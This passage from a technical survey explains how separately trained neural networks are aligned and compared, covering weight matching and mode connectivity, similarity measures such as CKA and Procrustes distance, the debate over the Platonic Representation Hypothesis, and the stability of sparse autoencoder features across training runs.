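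A tiny pair of networks shows how the search can fail. Each has one input, two hidden layers with two ReLU units each, and one output:

$$W_1^A = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1^B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2^A = W_2^B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3^A = (1\;\;0),\quad W_3^B = (0\;\;1).$$

Both networks output $2x$ for positive $x$. A uses the first unit in each layer and B uses the second, so swapping the units in both of B's hidden layers makes the networks identical. The total similarity for each choice is:

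| Hidden layers of B with swapped units | Total similarity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1 |
| Both | 10 |

From the original order, swapping either layer alone lowers the total from 8 to 1, so the search stops immediately. A network with the average of the unaligned weights outputs $x$ instead of $2x$. Weight matching would leave a barrier between these networks even though one is an exact reordering of the other.

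### What Git Re-Basin achieved

Ainsworth and colleagues compared weight matching, activation matching, and a slower method that learns the permutation by reducing the loss of the averaged network. On handwritten digits, all three removed the loss barrier between separately trained networks. The learned permutations gave the best results overall, by a small margin.

On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between VGG-16 networks and between ResNet-20 networks of standard width. The barriers shrank as the networks became wider and disappeared for wide ResNets, a first for separately trained ResNets. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that wider networks would do better there too. This would make sense if the units of a wide layer behave like many draws from one distribution, as Vyas and colleagues' results suggest. Each unit would then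 be more likely to have a close counterpart in the other network.

Alignment also helped to combine networks trained on different data. One ResNet-20 trained on 20% of the examples from half of CIFAR-100's classes and 80% of those from the other half. A second network trained on the remaining examples. After weight matching, averaging their weights produced a network with a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy. Averaging the two networks' predictions still worked better than averaging their weights.

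A barrier can remain even when units are matched correctly. In the first layer, averaging two units' incoming weights also averages the sums they compute. If those sums have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, their average has only $(1+\rho)/2$ times that variance. With $\rho = 0.5$, a quarter of the variance is lost, and similar losses in later layers can add up. This is why normalisation matters. Theus and colleagues note that Git Re-Basin removed the barrier for ResNets modified to use LayerNorm, and that later work extended the result to batch normalisation by recalculating its stored statistics after averaging.

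### One permutation for a whole training run

Benzing and colleagues showed that a permutation found after training could also align the initial weights of small fully connected networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, followed larger networks through training. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights and data orders, computed one permutation from the final weights, and applied it to every earlier pair of checkpoints. Without alignment, the error barrier between the finished networks was around 70 percentage points. With the single permutation, the barrier was 3–8 points at any time in training.

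When the researchers copied each of the two networks after about five epochs and trained the copies on new batch orders, the permutation that aligned the original pair also aligned the copies. This is consistent with the finding that most features keep their positions when copies start from a sufficiently trained network.

A pruning experiment gives more detailed evidence than a low barrier, which only shows that the average performs well. Pruning removes a network's smallest weights over several rounds of training and produces a mask, which records the connections to keep. Sharma and colleagues took the mask from network A, applied it to the reordered network B, reset B's remaining weights to an earlier state and retrained them. B matched the accuracy of the full network with as little as 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, A's mask never preserved B's accuracy. Because a mask selects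 individual connections, this result suggests that when a connection between two units is important in A, the connection between the matching units in B tends to be important too.

### From pairs to larger groups

Aligning networks in pairs does not guarantee that a larger group can share one arrangement. Suppose the best alignments between networks A, B and C match A's unit 12 with B's unit 40, and B's unit 40 with C's unit 7, but aligning A directly with C matches A's unit 12 with C's unit 9. Each pair could have a low barrier, but the matches would not give all three networks a consistent list of shared units.

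Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak connectivity, where each pair of networks may need its own permutation, from strong connectivity, where a single permutation of each network connects it to all the others. They argue that earlier experiments supported only the weak version. Researchers often quote the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues in the weak form too, but its formal statement implies strong connectivity if every reordering of a trained solution also counts as a trained solution.

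Sharma and colleagues tested for strong connectivity by training three networks, A, B and C, aligning A and B separately with C, and measuring the barrier between the reordered A and B. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier fell as width increased, but it remained much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. The trend suggests that very wide networks might share one arrangement, but it doesn't establish that they do.

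Git Re-Basin's method for merging many networks repeatedly aligns each one with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that an average of unaligned networks usually performs badly, which makes it a poor target for alignment. The paper instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs until one is left. Theus and colleagues cite an argument by Ito and colleagues that weight matching gives more consistent results across several networks than learning permutations from the loss, since the learned permutations may fit a particular pair too closely.

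### When the search finds no alignment

Finding one permutation that works proves that an alignment exists, but a failed search doesn't rule one out. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for realistically wide networks, because there are too many permutations to check.

Sharma and colleagues found real examples of such failures. Weight matching left a barrier between the networks at checkpoints from before about epoch 80. The permutation computed at the end of training nearly eliminated the barrier at almost all of these checkpoints, so weight matching had missed a good alignment. Heavily pruned networks also aligned better with a permutation computed before pruning than with one computed afterward.

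Weight matching relies on large weights, which tend to appear late in training. Removing a network's smallest weights did not affect the matching, while removing weights at random made it worse. Layers near the input could be aligned earlier in training than deeper ones. Activation matching was usually more reliable than weight matching, although the two methods performed equally well on wide, fully trained networks.

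Narrow networks are still hard to explain. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that either their methods miss good permutations or the networks differ in some way other than the order of their neurons. Split features could be one such difference.

### Aligning transformers

Reordering the units is not enough for transformers, because two models can also hold their residual streams in different rotations. Suppose one block writes a feature to the stream along a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, and a later block reads along the same direction. In a rotated copy, both use $R\mathbf{u}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{u}$ and $R\mathbf{u}$, averaging the two models' weights passes the feature on with strength

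$$\left\lVert\frac{\mathbf{u}+R\mathbf{u}}{2}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}.$$

In a stream with hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation makes most directions almost perpendicular to their original directions. The feature then arrives at about half strength, mixed with interference from other features. Permuting the stream's coordinates cannot undo an arbitrary rotation.

Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to allow for this. They collect the weights that connect to the residual stream in two matrices, $R_A$ and $R_B$, with one column per stream coordinate, and find the rotation or reflection $O$ that minimises $\lVert R_A - R_B O\rVert^2$. An exact solution is $O = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition of $R_B^\top R_A$.

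They match attention heads by their query-key and value-output products, written here as $QK$ and $OV$. Once both models are in the same stream coordinates, the cost of pairing head $j$ of A with head $k$ of B is

$$\lVert QK_j^A - QK_k^B\rVert^2 + \lVert OV_j^A - OV_k^B\rVert^2.$$

The Hungarian algorithm then finds the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. As before, MLP units are matched by their weights in the shared stream coordinates. An optional last stage, learned matching, adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to reduce the loss of blends near the midpoint.

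Theus and colleagues tested these methods on six-layer vision transformers and a six-layer version of GPT-2. The loss barriers were:

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

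The last two rows differ only in which transformations the method may apply to the stream, so they show that much of the remaining barrier came from rotation. Learned matching also depended on its starting point. On CIFAR-10, it removed the barrier within one or two epochs when it started from the weight-matching solution, but otherwise a barrier remained after 15 epochs.

Learned matching paired essentially the same heads and MLP units as before. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation, mainly by angles below 45 degrees. The rotation that weight matching had found was close to arbitrary, with angles spread almost evenly around the circle, as McCann's results would suggest.

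Averaging can also go wrong inside a single head. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, consider two identical heads, one of which has its query weights multiplied by $c$ and its key weights divided by $c$. Averaging the query and key weights separately multiplies the attention scores by

$$\frac{(1+c)(1+1/c)}{4}.$$

With $c = 10$, the scores roughly triple, even though the original heads give identical scores on every input. Maurya and colleagues avoid this by merging the products of the query and key weights, then splitting the result into two matrices. Their method combines models fine-tuned from the same starting model, which is easier than aligning models with different initial weights.

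Mixture-of-experts models add another level of reordering. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, under certain conditions, the gate has only two symmetries: reordering the experts along with their gating weights, and adding the same amount to every expert's score. After matching the experts, they found low-loss straight paths between separately trained models of several designs.

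#### Models with billions of parameters

Li and Shen (June 2026) applied learned matching to much larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They used pairs of public models with the same architecture. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version without duplicates. In the 1.8-billion-parameter pair, from Hugging Face, each model was trained on a different collection.

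| Pair | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone did not help the larger models. For Pythia-1B, it raised the barrier slightly, from 4.60 to 4.75. Li and Shen therefore kept its pairing of heads and MLP units but trained the remaining transformations, including those inside attention heads, on text from Wikipedia. Training took 20,000 to 50,000 steps, or about a day on four graphics cards for the largest models.

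They also transformed both models instead of aligning one with a fixed target. This adds no new alignments, because two transformations can always be combined into one, but it makes good alignments easier to find. For Pythia-160M, it reduced the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

The low barriers overstate how well the models match. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity is about 13 at both ends of the path and 15.7 at the midpoint, but it falls below 10 a tenth of the way from either end. The blends have probably adapted to the Wikipedia text used for alignment, while the end points cannot, because their transformations leave their outputs unchanged. The loss at the midpoint is almost 0.5 higher than at the best point on the path, compared with a reported barrier of 0.18.

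The aligned blends also lost ability on other tasks. On the science test SciQ, the original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of questions correctly, but the blend answered only 64.4%. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above chance. Li and Shen suggest that training the alignment on more text might help. They do not state whether the models in each pair started from the same initial weights, so the barriers may differ from those between models with different seeds.

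### Networks without interchangeable units

Removing symmetry before training is another way to test whether it causes loss barriers. Theory can settle the question for linear networks, where any invertible matrix can be inserted between two layers if its inverse follows it. Matrices with positive and negative determinants form two disconnected sets, so some zero-loss solutions have no zero-loss path between them. Swapping two units flips the sign of the determinant and moves a solution to the other set. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that permutations can connect all the zero-loss solutions of such networks, though the paths may be curved.

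For nonlinear networks, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, designed two kinds of asymmetric network. One kind fixes some of each unit's incoming weights at random values that training cannot change, in a different pattern for every unit. The other uses a nonlinear function that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix $F$:

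$$\sigma(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(F\mathbf{x})\odot\mathbf{x},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Separately trained networks share the same fixed numbers, so unit 12 has the same distinguishing marks in each. Averaging the weights of two networks without aligning them produced these increases in test loss at the midpoint, with Git Re-Basin's results for ordinary networks included for comparison:

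| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, aligned by Git Re-Basin | Mixing nonlinearity | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The fixed weights nearly eliminated the barrier in the wide ResNet, which is strong evidence that interchangeable units cause much of the barrier in ordinary networks. They also worked better than aligning ordinary networks after training. Lim and colleagues suggest that this may be because Git Re-Basin missed the best permutations, because other symmetries matter, or because fixed weights help in some other way.

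The third possibility is plausible, because fixing weights changes more than the symmetry. Lim and colleagues also followed the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. The loss fell steadily in all 300 asymmetric ResNets with fixed weights, but in only 26.3% of ordinary ones. Each line stays within a single training run, so two networks putting their features in different places cannot alone explain the difference.

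Removing exact symmetry isn't enough to eliminate the barrier. Lim and colleagues prove that the mixing nonlinearity has no permutation symmetry, but a large barrier remained when they used it. The fixed weights also had to be much larger than typical initial weights to work well. A plausible explanation is that a small asymmetry makes one arrangement only slightly better than another, so training can still end in either.

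Large fixed weights might also make a feature land in the same unit in every run, but Lim and colleagues did not examine individual units. The trained asymmetric networks were often about as far apart in weight space as ordinary networks, so they did not need similar weights to average well.

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, took the opposite approach and made symmetry stricter. They trained small attention-only transformers to classify points from examples in the input. At every layer, they randomly permuted the feature and label coordinates before attention and restored the order afterwards. Using a new permutation on each pass prevented the model from relying on particular coordinates, whereas the weights could have absorbed a fixed one. The resulting weights had a regular pattern from which they could read off the model's update rule. When they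 averaged predictions over five training runs, the constrained and ordinary models behaved almost identically. The method requires a task in which the coordinates are interchangeable, so it would not directly apply to most language models.

### Matched units with different features

A low barrier after alignment does not show that each matched pair of units computes the same feature. Suppose network A recognises stop signs with a unit that measures their octagonal shape, $o$, while B uses a unit that measures the word "STOP", $s$. Both units have the same outgoing weights, so weight matching could pair them. The relevant part of the averaged network then computes

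$$\mathrm{relu}\left(\frac{o+s}{2}\right).$$

On an ordinary stop sign, $o = s = 1$, so A, B and their average all give 1. On signs with neither property, all three give 0. There is no barrier on these images, and the two units' activations are perfectly correlated. But on a stop sign whose lettering has worn off, A gives 1, B gives 0 and the average gives 0.5.

The barrier is also a single number for the whole network. A few badly matched pairs in a layer of 512 units may hardly affect the loss, especially if other units do similar work. To find out whether a particular feature has moved from one unit to another, researchers need to compare the two units directly, using inputs that separate the likely alternatives, such as octagonal signs without lettering. They can also remove each unit from its network and check whether the same predictions change.

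## Comparing layers without matching their units

Researchers can also compare two layers without pairing units, by testing whether the layers have the same overall geometry or contain the same information in any form. These tests differ in how much information about a feature's position they discard. Discarding more makes agreement easier to find, but the result then shows less about where the features are.

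Most of these measures start from both layers' activations on the same $M$ inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the matrices of these activations, one for each layer, with one row per input and one column per unit. We subtract each column's average, then divide each matrix by a constant so that its squared entries add up to 1.

### Ignoring the order of the units

The strictest measure is the smallest distance between the two matrices after the best reordering of $Y$'s columns:

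$$d_{\text{perm}}(X,Y) = \min_{P}\lVert X - YP\rVert_F.$$

Here $P$ is a permutation matrix and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This one-to-one distance requires layers of equal width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extended it to unequal widths by letting each unit split its weight among several units in the other layer. Each of the $N_x$ units in $X$ distributes a total weight of $1/N_x$ among the units of $Y$, and each of the $N_y$ units in $Y$ must receive a total of $1/N_y$. The soft matching score is the weighted average correlation between matched units, under the distribution that maximizes it.

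Best-partner scores can make a wide enough layer look similar to almost any other layer, a flaw that soft matching avoids. Suppose one layer has three units, a second has three others that are uncorrelated with them, and a third has copies of all six. Both small layers have an average best-partner correlation of 1 with the wide layer, but 0 with each other. The soft matching score between either small layer and the wide one is only 0.5, because half of the wide layer's units have no counterpart in the small layer.

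Uneven duplication also lowers the score. If one layer has two uncorrelated units, $a$ and $b$, and another has three copies of $a$ and one of $b$, the score is 0.75, although both layers represent the same two features.

### Ignoring rotation

Procrustes distance replaces the permutation with any rotation or reflection $Q$. For layers of equal width,

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*},$$

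where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form also works when the widths differ.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the layers through their similarities between inputs. The matrix $K_X = XX^\top$ has an entry for every pair of inputs, equal to the dot product of their activations. Linear CKA is

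$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y\rangle}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Rotating a layer changes $X$ to $XQ$, but $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so CKA stays the same.

Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units, $a$ and $b$, with equal variance, and network B has the units

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

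These are the red and blue units from the road-sign example, with B's units rescaled. After normalisation, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both equal $\tfrac12 I$, and

$$X^\top Y = \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $X^\top Y$ add up to $\tfrac12$, and the denominator of CKA is also $\tfrac12$, so CKA is exactly 1. The singular values of $X^\top Y$ are both $\tfrac12$, which makes the Procrustes distance 0. Every correlation between a unit of A and a unit of B has an absolute value of about 0.71. CKA and the Procrustes distance show that the layers have identical geometry, while the correlations show that no unit of one layer has an exact counterpart in the other.

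### Ignoring any invertible linear map

Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer does not change the correlations, because different weights can produce the same sums.

The table compares A's original two units with three altered versions: one swapped, one rotated as above, and one with $b$ shrunk to a tenth of its size.

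| Measure | Value for identical layers | Swapped | Rotated | One unit shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one distance | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Average canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters for ReLU networks because larger outgoing weights can exactly offset a unit's smaller activations. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with the same features in the same units and still have a CKA well below 1.

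Canonical correlation can find a perfect match between unrelated layers when there are too few test inputs. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, some weighted sum of its units can usually reproduce any pattern over those inputs. Researchers often reduce this problem by first keeping only the directions with the most variance.

Training can also affect whether two runs differ by a rotation or by a more general linear map. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their input using only linear layers. Two runs can therefore differ by any invertible map between those layers. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of perfect CKA at any finite sample size, because the initial weights had set a different map in each run. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably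 from 4,096 training examples upward, because weight decay fixes the geometry and leaves only rotations free. Several of the theory's predictions failed in nonlinear image networks, so it explains only some of the differences between ordinary runs.

### Connecting two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. It connects the first layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trained layer. If this layer is linear with a bias, it can compensate for reordering, rotation, rescaling and many other differences in how the two networks arrange their features.

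In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together image classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, and the combined networks still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The unit matches that Li and colleagues found also became rarer with depth. Later researchers connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the combination could caption images.

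Good performance shows that the first network provides what the second needs, but the layers need not have the same features. Suppose the early layers of road-sign network A feed the later layers of B. The connecting layer can discard A's watermark feature, so the combined network works even though B has no such feature. The connecting layer is trained on the task, so it might also do some of the computation itself, especially if it is large.

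### Testing whether networks share unit axes

Procrustes distance and CKA cannot show whether unit axes have any special role, because both measures stay the same when the axes are rotated. To test for such a role, Khosla and Williams took two trained networks, gradually rotated the activations of one towards a random set of axes, and recalculated the soft matching score along the way. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation should not change the score on average.

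The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late convolutional layers. This held when comparing ResNet-20 networks with different seeds, ResNet-20 with VGG-16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. These networks therefore share unit axes more than chance would produce, though far from perfectly. Khosla and colleagues later found similarly privileged axes in vision and hearing networks and in sensory areas of the brain.

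Language models show a smaller effect. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-160M with 12 other models on 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to pair each unit of the target model with the best-matching unit in the other model, then measured the pair's correlation on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation fell in all 12 model comparisons, but by less than 10% on average. A rotation chosen to maximise the match gave a higher correlation than the original axes.

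One of the 12 models was another Pythia-160M with a different seed. Its correlation was higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered the correlation by about as much as in the other pairs. Sharing an architecture seems to have made the models' overall geometry more similar without making their individual axes much more alike.

The same test gave similar results for brain activity. When de Varda and colleagues matched model units to small regions of the language network in human brains, random rotation reduced the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

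The small effect in language models fits the evidence that Adam gives the residual stream a few special axes. Those axes could also make the others seem more widely shared across networks than they are. If a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, a random rotation mixes them into every axis and makes all the axes resemble one another. Matching scores could then fall even if most of the original axes were arbitrary. Standardising the coordinates before rotating them would reduce this problem.

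#### Evidence against a single shared arrangement

Two networks' units can match better than chance and still differ greatly. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, measured the average match between the units of separately trained ResNet-20 networks after the best reordering. The match stayed nearly constant as the networks became up to 32 times wider. The loss barrier after alignment shrank over the same range, so closer matches between units cannot explain the smaller barrier.

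Wider networks' greater tolerance to noise is a better explanation for the low barriers between them. When Brown and colleagues averaged a trained network's weights with random weights of the same size, accuracy fell less in wider networks. The barrier between two trained networks also shrank with width, even without reordering the units. Low barriers in wide networks are therefore weaker evidence of shared features than they seem.

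Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. This need not contradict the rotation tests, because their baseline is a random rotation rather than an untrained network. Units in an untrained network may all respond to simple properties such as brightness, which would make them easy to pair. Training can make units more varied, and so harder to match, while still aligning them better than a random rotation would.

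Later layers cannot fully learn to undo a random rotation of the unit axes. When Brown and colleagues rotated and froze successive layers, retraining the rest each time, accuracy fell about as much as if they had left the frozen layers untrained. The unit axes therefore matter within each network, even though separate training runs produce different sets of features along them.

Two runs agreed more closely when the researchers gave them the same early layers. They copied the first two blocks from one network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. This substantially improved the match between units in ConvNeXt and vision transformer models. It also reduced the error when they stitched two ConvNeXt models together without a connecting layer, which works only if units with the same index have compatible functions. Residual connections may carry the arrangement of the frozen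 blocks forward to later layers.

Khosla and Williams suggest that elementwise nonlinearities explain the shared axes, but these nonlinearities don't determine which feature lies along each axis. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes the shared axes to the constraints of the task, and a demanding task could limit which features can usefully lie along those axes.

### The dispute over convergence

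The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, is the much broader claim that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation.

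Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then calculates the fraction of these neighbours that the two models share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, even though the language models had been trained only on text.

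#### Chance agreement

The first major objection concerned chance. Linear CKA is usually above zero even for unrelated layers. Shi and colleagues give its average after random shuffling as

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{M-1},$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ measure how many directions each layer effectively uses. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10 if both layers use 100 directions and 0.49 if they use 500. Larger models can therefore look more alike simply because their activations vary in more directions. Deeper models have a further advantage when researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from.

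In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image. They recalculated the best score after every shuffle and used the upper end of these scores as a new zero point. This lowered the correlation with language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, so they proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

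Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The shuffled scores depend mainly on the layer that uses the most directions, which may not be the layer with the best real match. For three LLaMA models, correcting the maximum over layers changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance and kept the original preprocessing, the trend in CKA kept its sign in all four model families, but with a different preprocessing step, the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed for one family. The researchers conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question.

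#### Coarse and fine agreement

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be whatever other car is there, but among millions of inputs, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours in an image model and a language model, and found that the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Overlap between models of the same kind of input stayed much higher.

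When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. The models therefore form similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words, which suggests that information missing from the captions is not the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on reasoning benchmarks.

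Shi and colleagues measured the same effect in pairs of models, some more alike than others. As the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision models and language models given captions fell by about 90%. Their fitted slopes imply a fall of roughly 60% between vision models, but only about 4% between Pythia-410M models with different seeds. So networks that differ only in their seeds can agree on fine distinctions even when vision and language models do not.

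Global agreement may also remain if we ignore exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the inputs into a tree with the smallest total length for each model, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. Better models shared more links, even after correction for chance, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree. Much of this evidence overlaps with neighbour agreement, since Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

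*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The measurements support the narrower conclusion that capable models often group inputs alike, most reliably when they process the same kind of data. This agreement weakens as the comparison becomes more detailed.

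### Why similar geometry does not identify shared features

Even perfect agreement in geometry does not determine which features the units measure. In the rotated example, A's units measure $a$ and $b$, while B's measure their sum and difference. Rotating B by any other angle would change the features its units measure but leave CKA the same. The similarities between inputs contain no information about which axes to use, so they cannot identify features to match.

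A Procrustes fit gives a rotation from one layer to the other. If researchers already know a feature's direction in one network, they can use the rotation to predict its direction in the other, and some methods transfer whole dictionaries of learned features this way. The fit alone doesn't identify which directions are features.

High but imperfect agreement can also hide many missing features. Suppose two layers share one feature with variance 100, and each has 50 more features, with variance 1, that the other lacks. If all the features are uncorrelated, linear CKA is

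$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+50} \approx 0.995.$$

Each layer has 51 features and they share only one, but CKA is nearly 1 because it gives most weight to directions with large variance. Real comparisons can have a similar imbalance. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of image and language models, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. The image and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much when measured by ranking the distances between all pairs of images.

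Neighbour overlap has a different limitation, because different features can group the same inputs together. For example, the octagon and "STOP" detectors would both place ordinary stop signs close to one another. Kwok and colleagues point out that similar representations also don't guarantee that two networks' weights can be averaged.

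## Comparing networks through learned feature dictionaries

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find which directions in a layer are features. Similarities between inputs are not enough to identify these directions, so researchers also assume that each input contains only a few of the many features the layer can represent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another network's activations. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$, it computes

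$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each hidden unit is one entry in a dictionary. Row $i$ of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when entry $i$ is active, and column $i$ of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the entry adds to the reconstruction. A dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has units, so features in superposition can each have their own entry.

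The original version uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i,$$

with every decoder direction fixed at length 1. The second term, called an L1 penalty, keeps most entries at zero. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input.

The road-sign networks show how sparsity favours some directions over others. Network B has one unit for the sum of red and blue and another for their difference. After rescaling, a purely red sign of strength 1 gives each unit an activation of about 0.71. Describing the sign along B's unit axes takes two dictionary entries, whose activations add up to 1.41, while describing it along the red direction takes one entry with an activation of 1. If red and blue rarely occur together, the dictionary that describes B's activations most sparsely has one entry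 per colour, as it would for network A.

This works for any orientation of the layer. If a rotation $R$ turns $\mathbf{h}$ into $R\mathbf{h}$, the weights $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$ and $RW_{\text{dec}}$ give the same entry activations and the same penalty as before.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) considers a layer that some sparse dictionary describes exactly, with sufficiently distinct directions and a rich enough range of inputs. It proves that any other such dictionary of the same size and sparsity has the same entries in a different order. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active entries for some inputs. However, real dictionaries describe a layer only approximately, and training may not find the best one.

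### Two dictionaries for one network

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so its dictionary can depend on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this by training two autoencoders on the sixth MLP of the same language model, Pythia-160M. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries. The autoencoders saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

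Reordering a dictionary's entries has no effect on its reconstructions, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair entries across dictionaries. They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once to maximise the cosine similarity between encoder rows and once for decoder columns. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries met this standard, and the figure fell to 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B.

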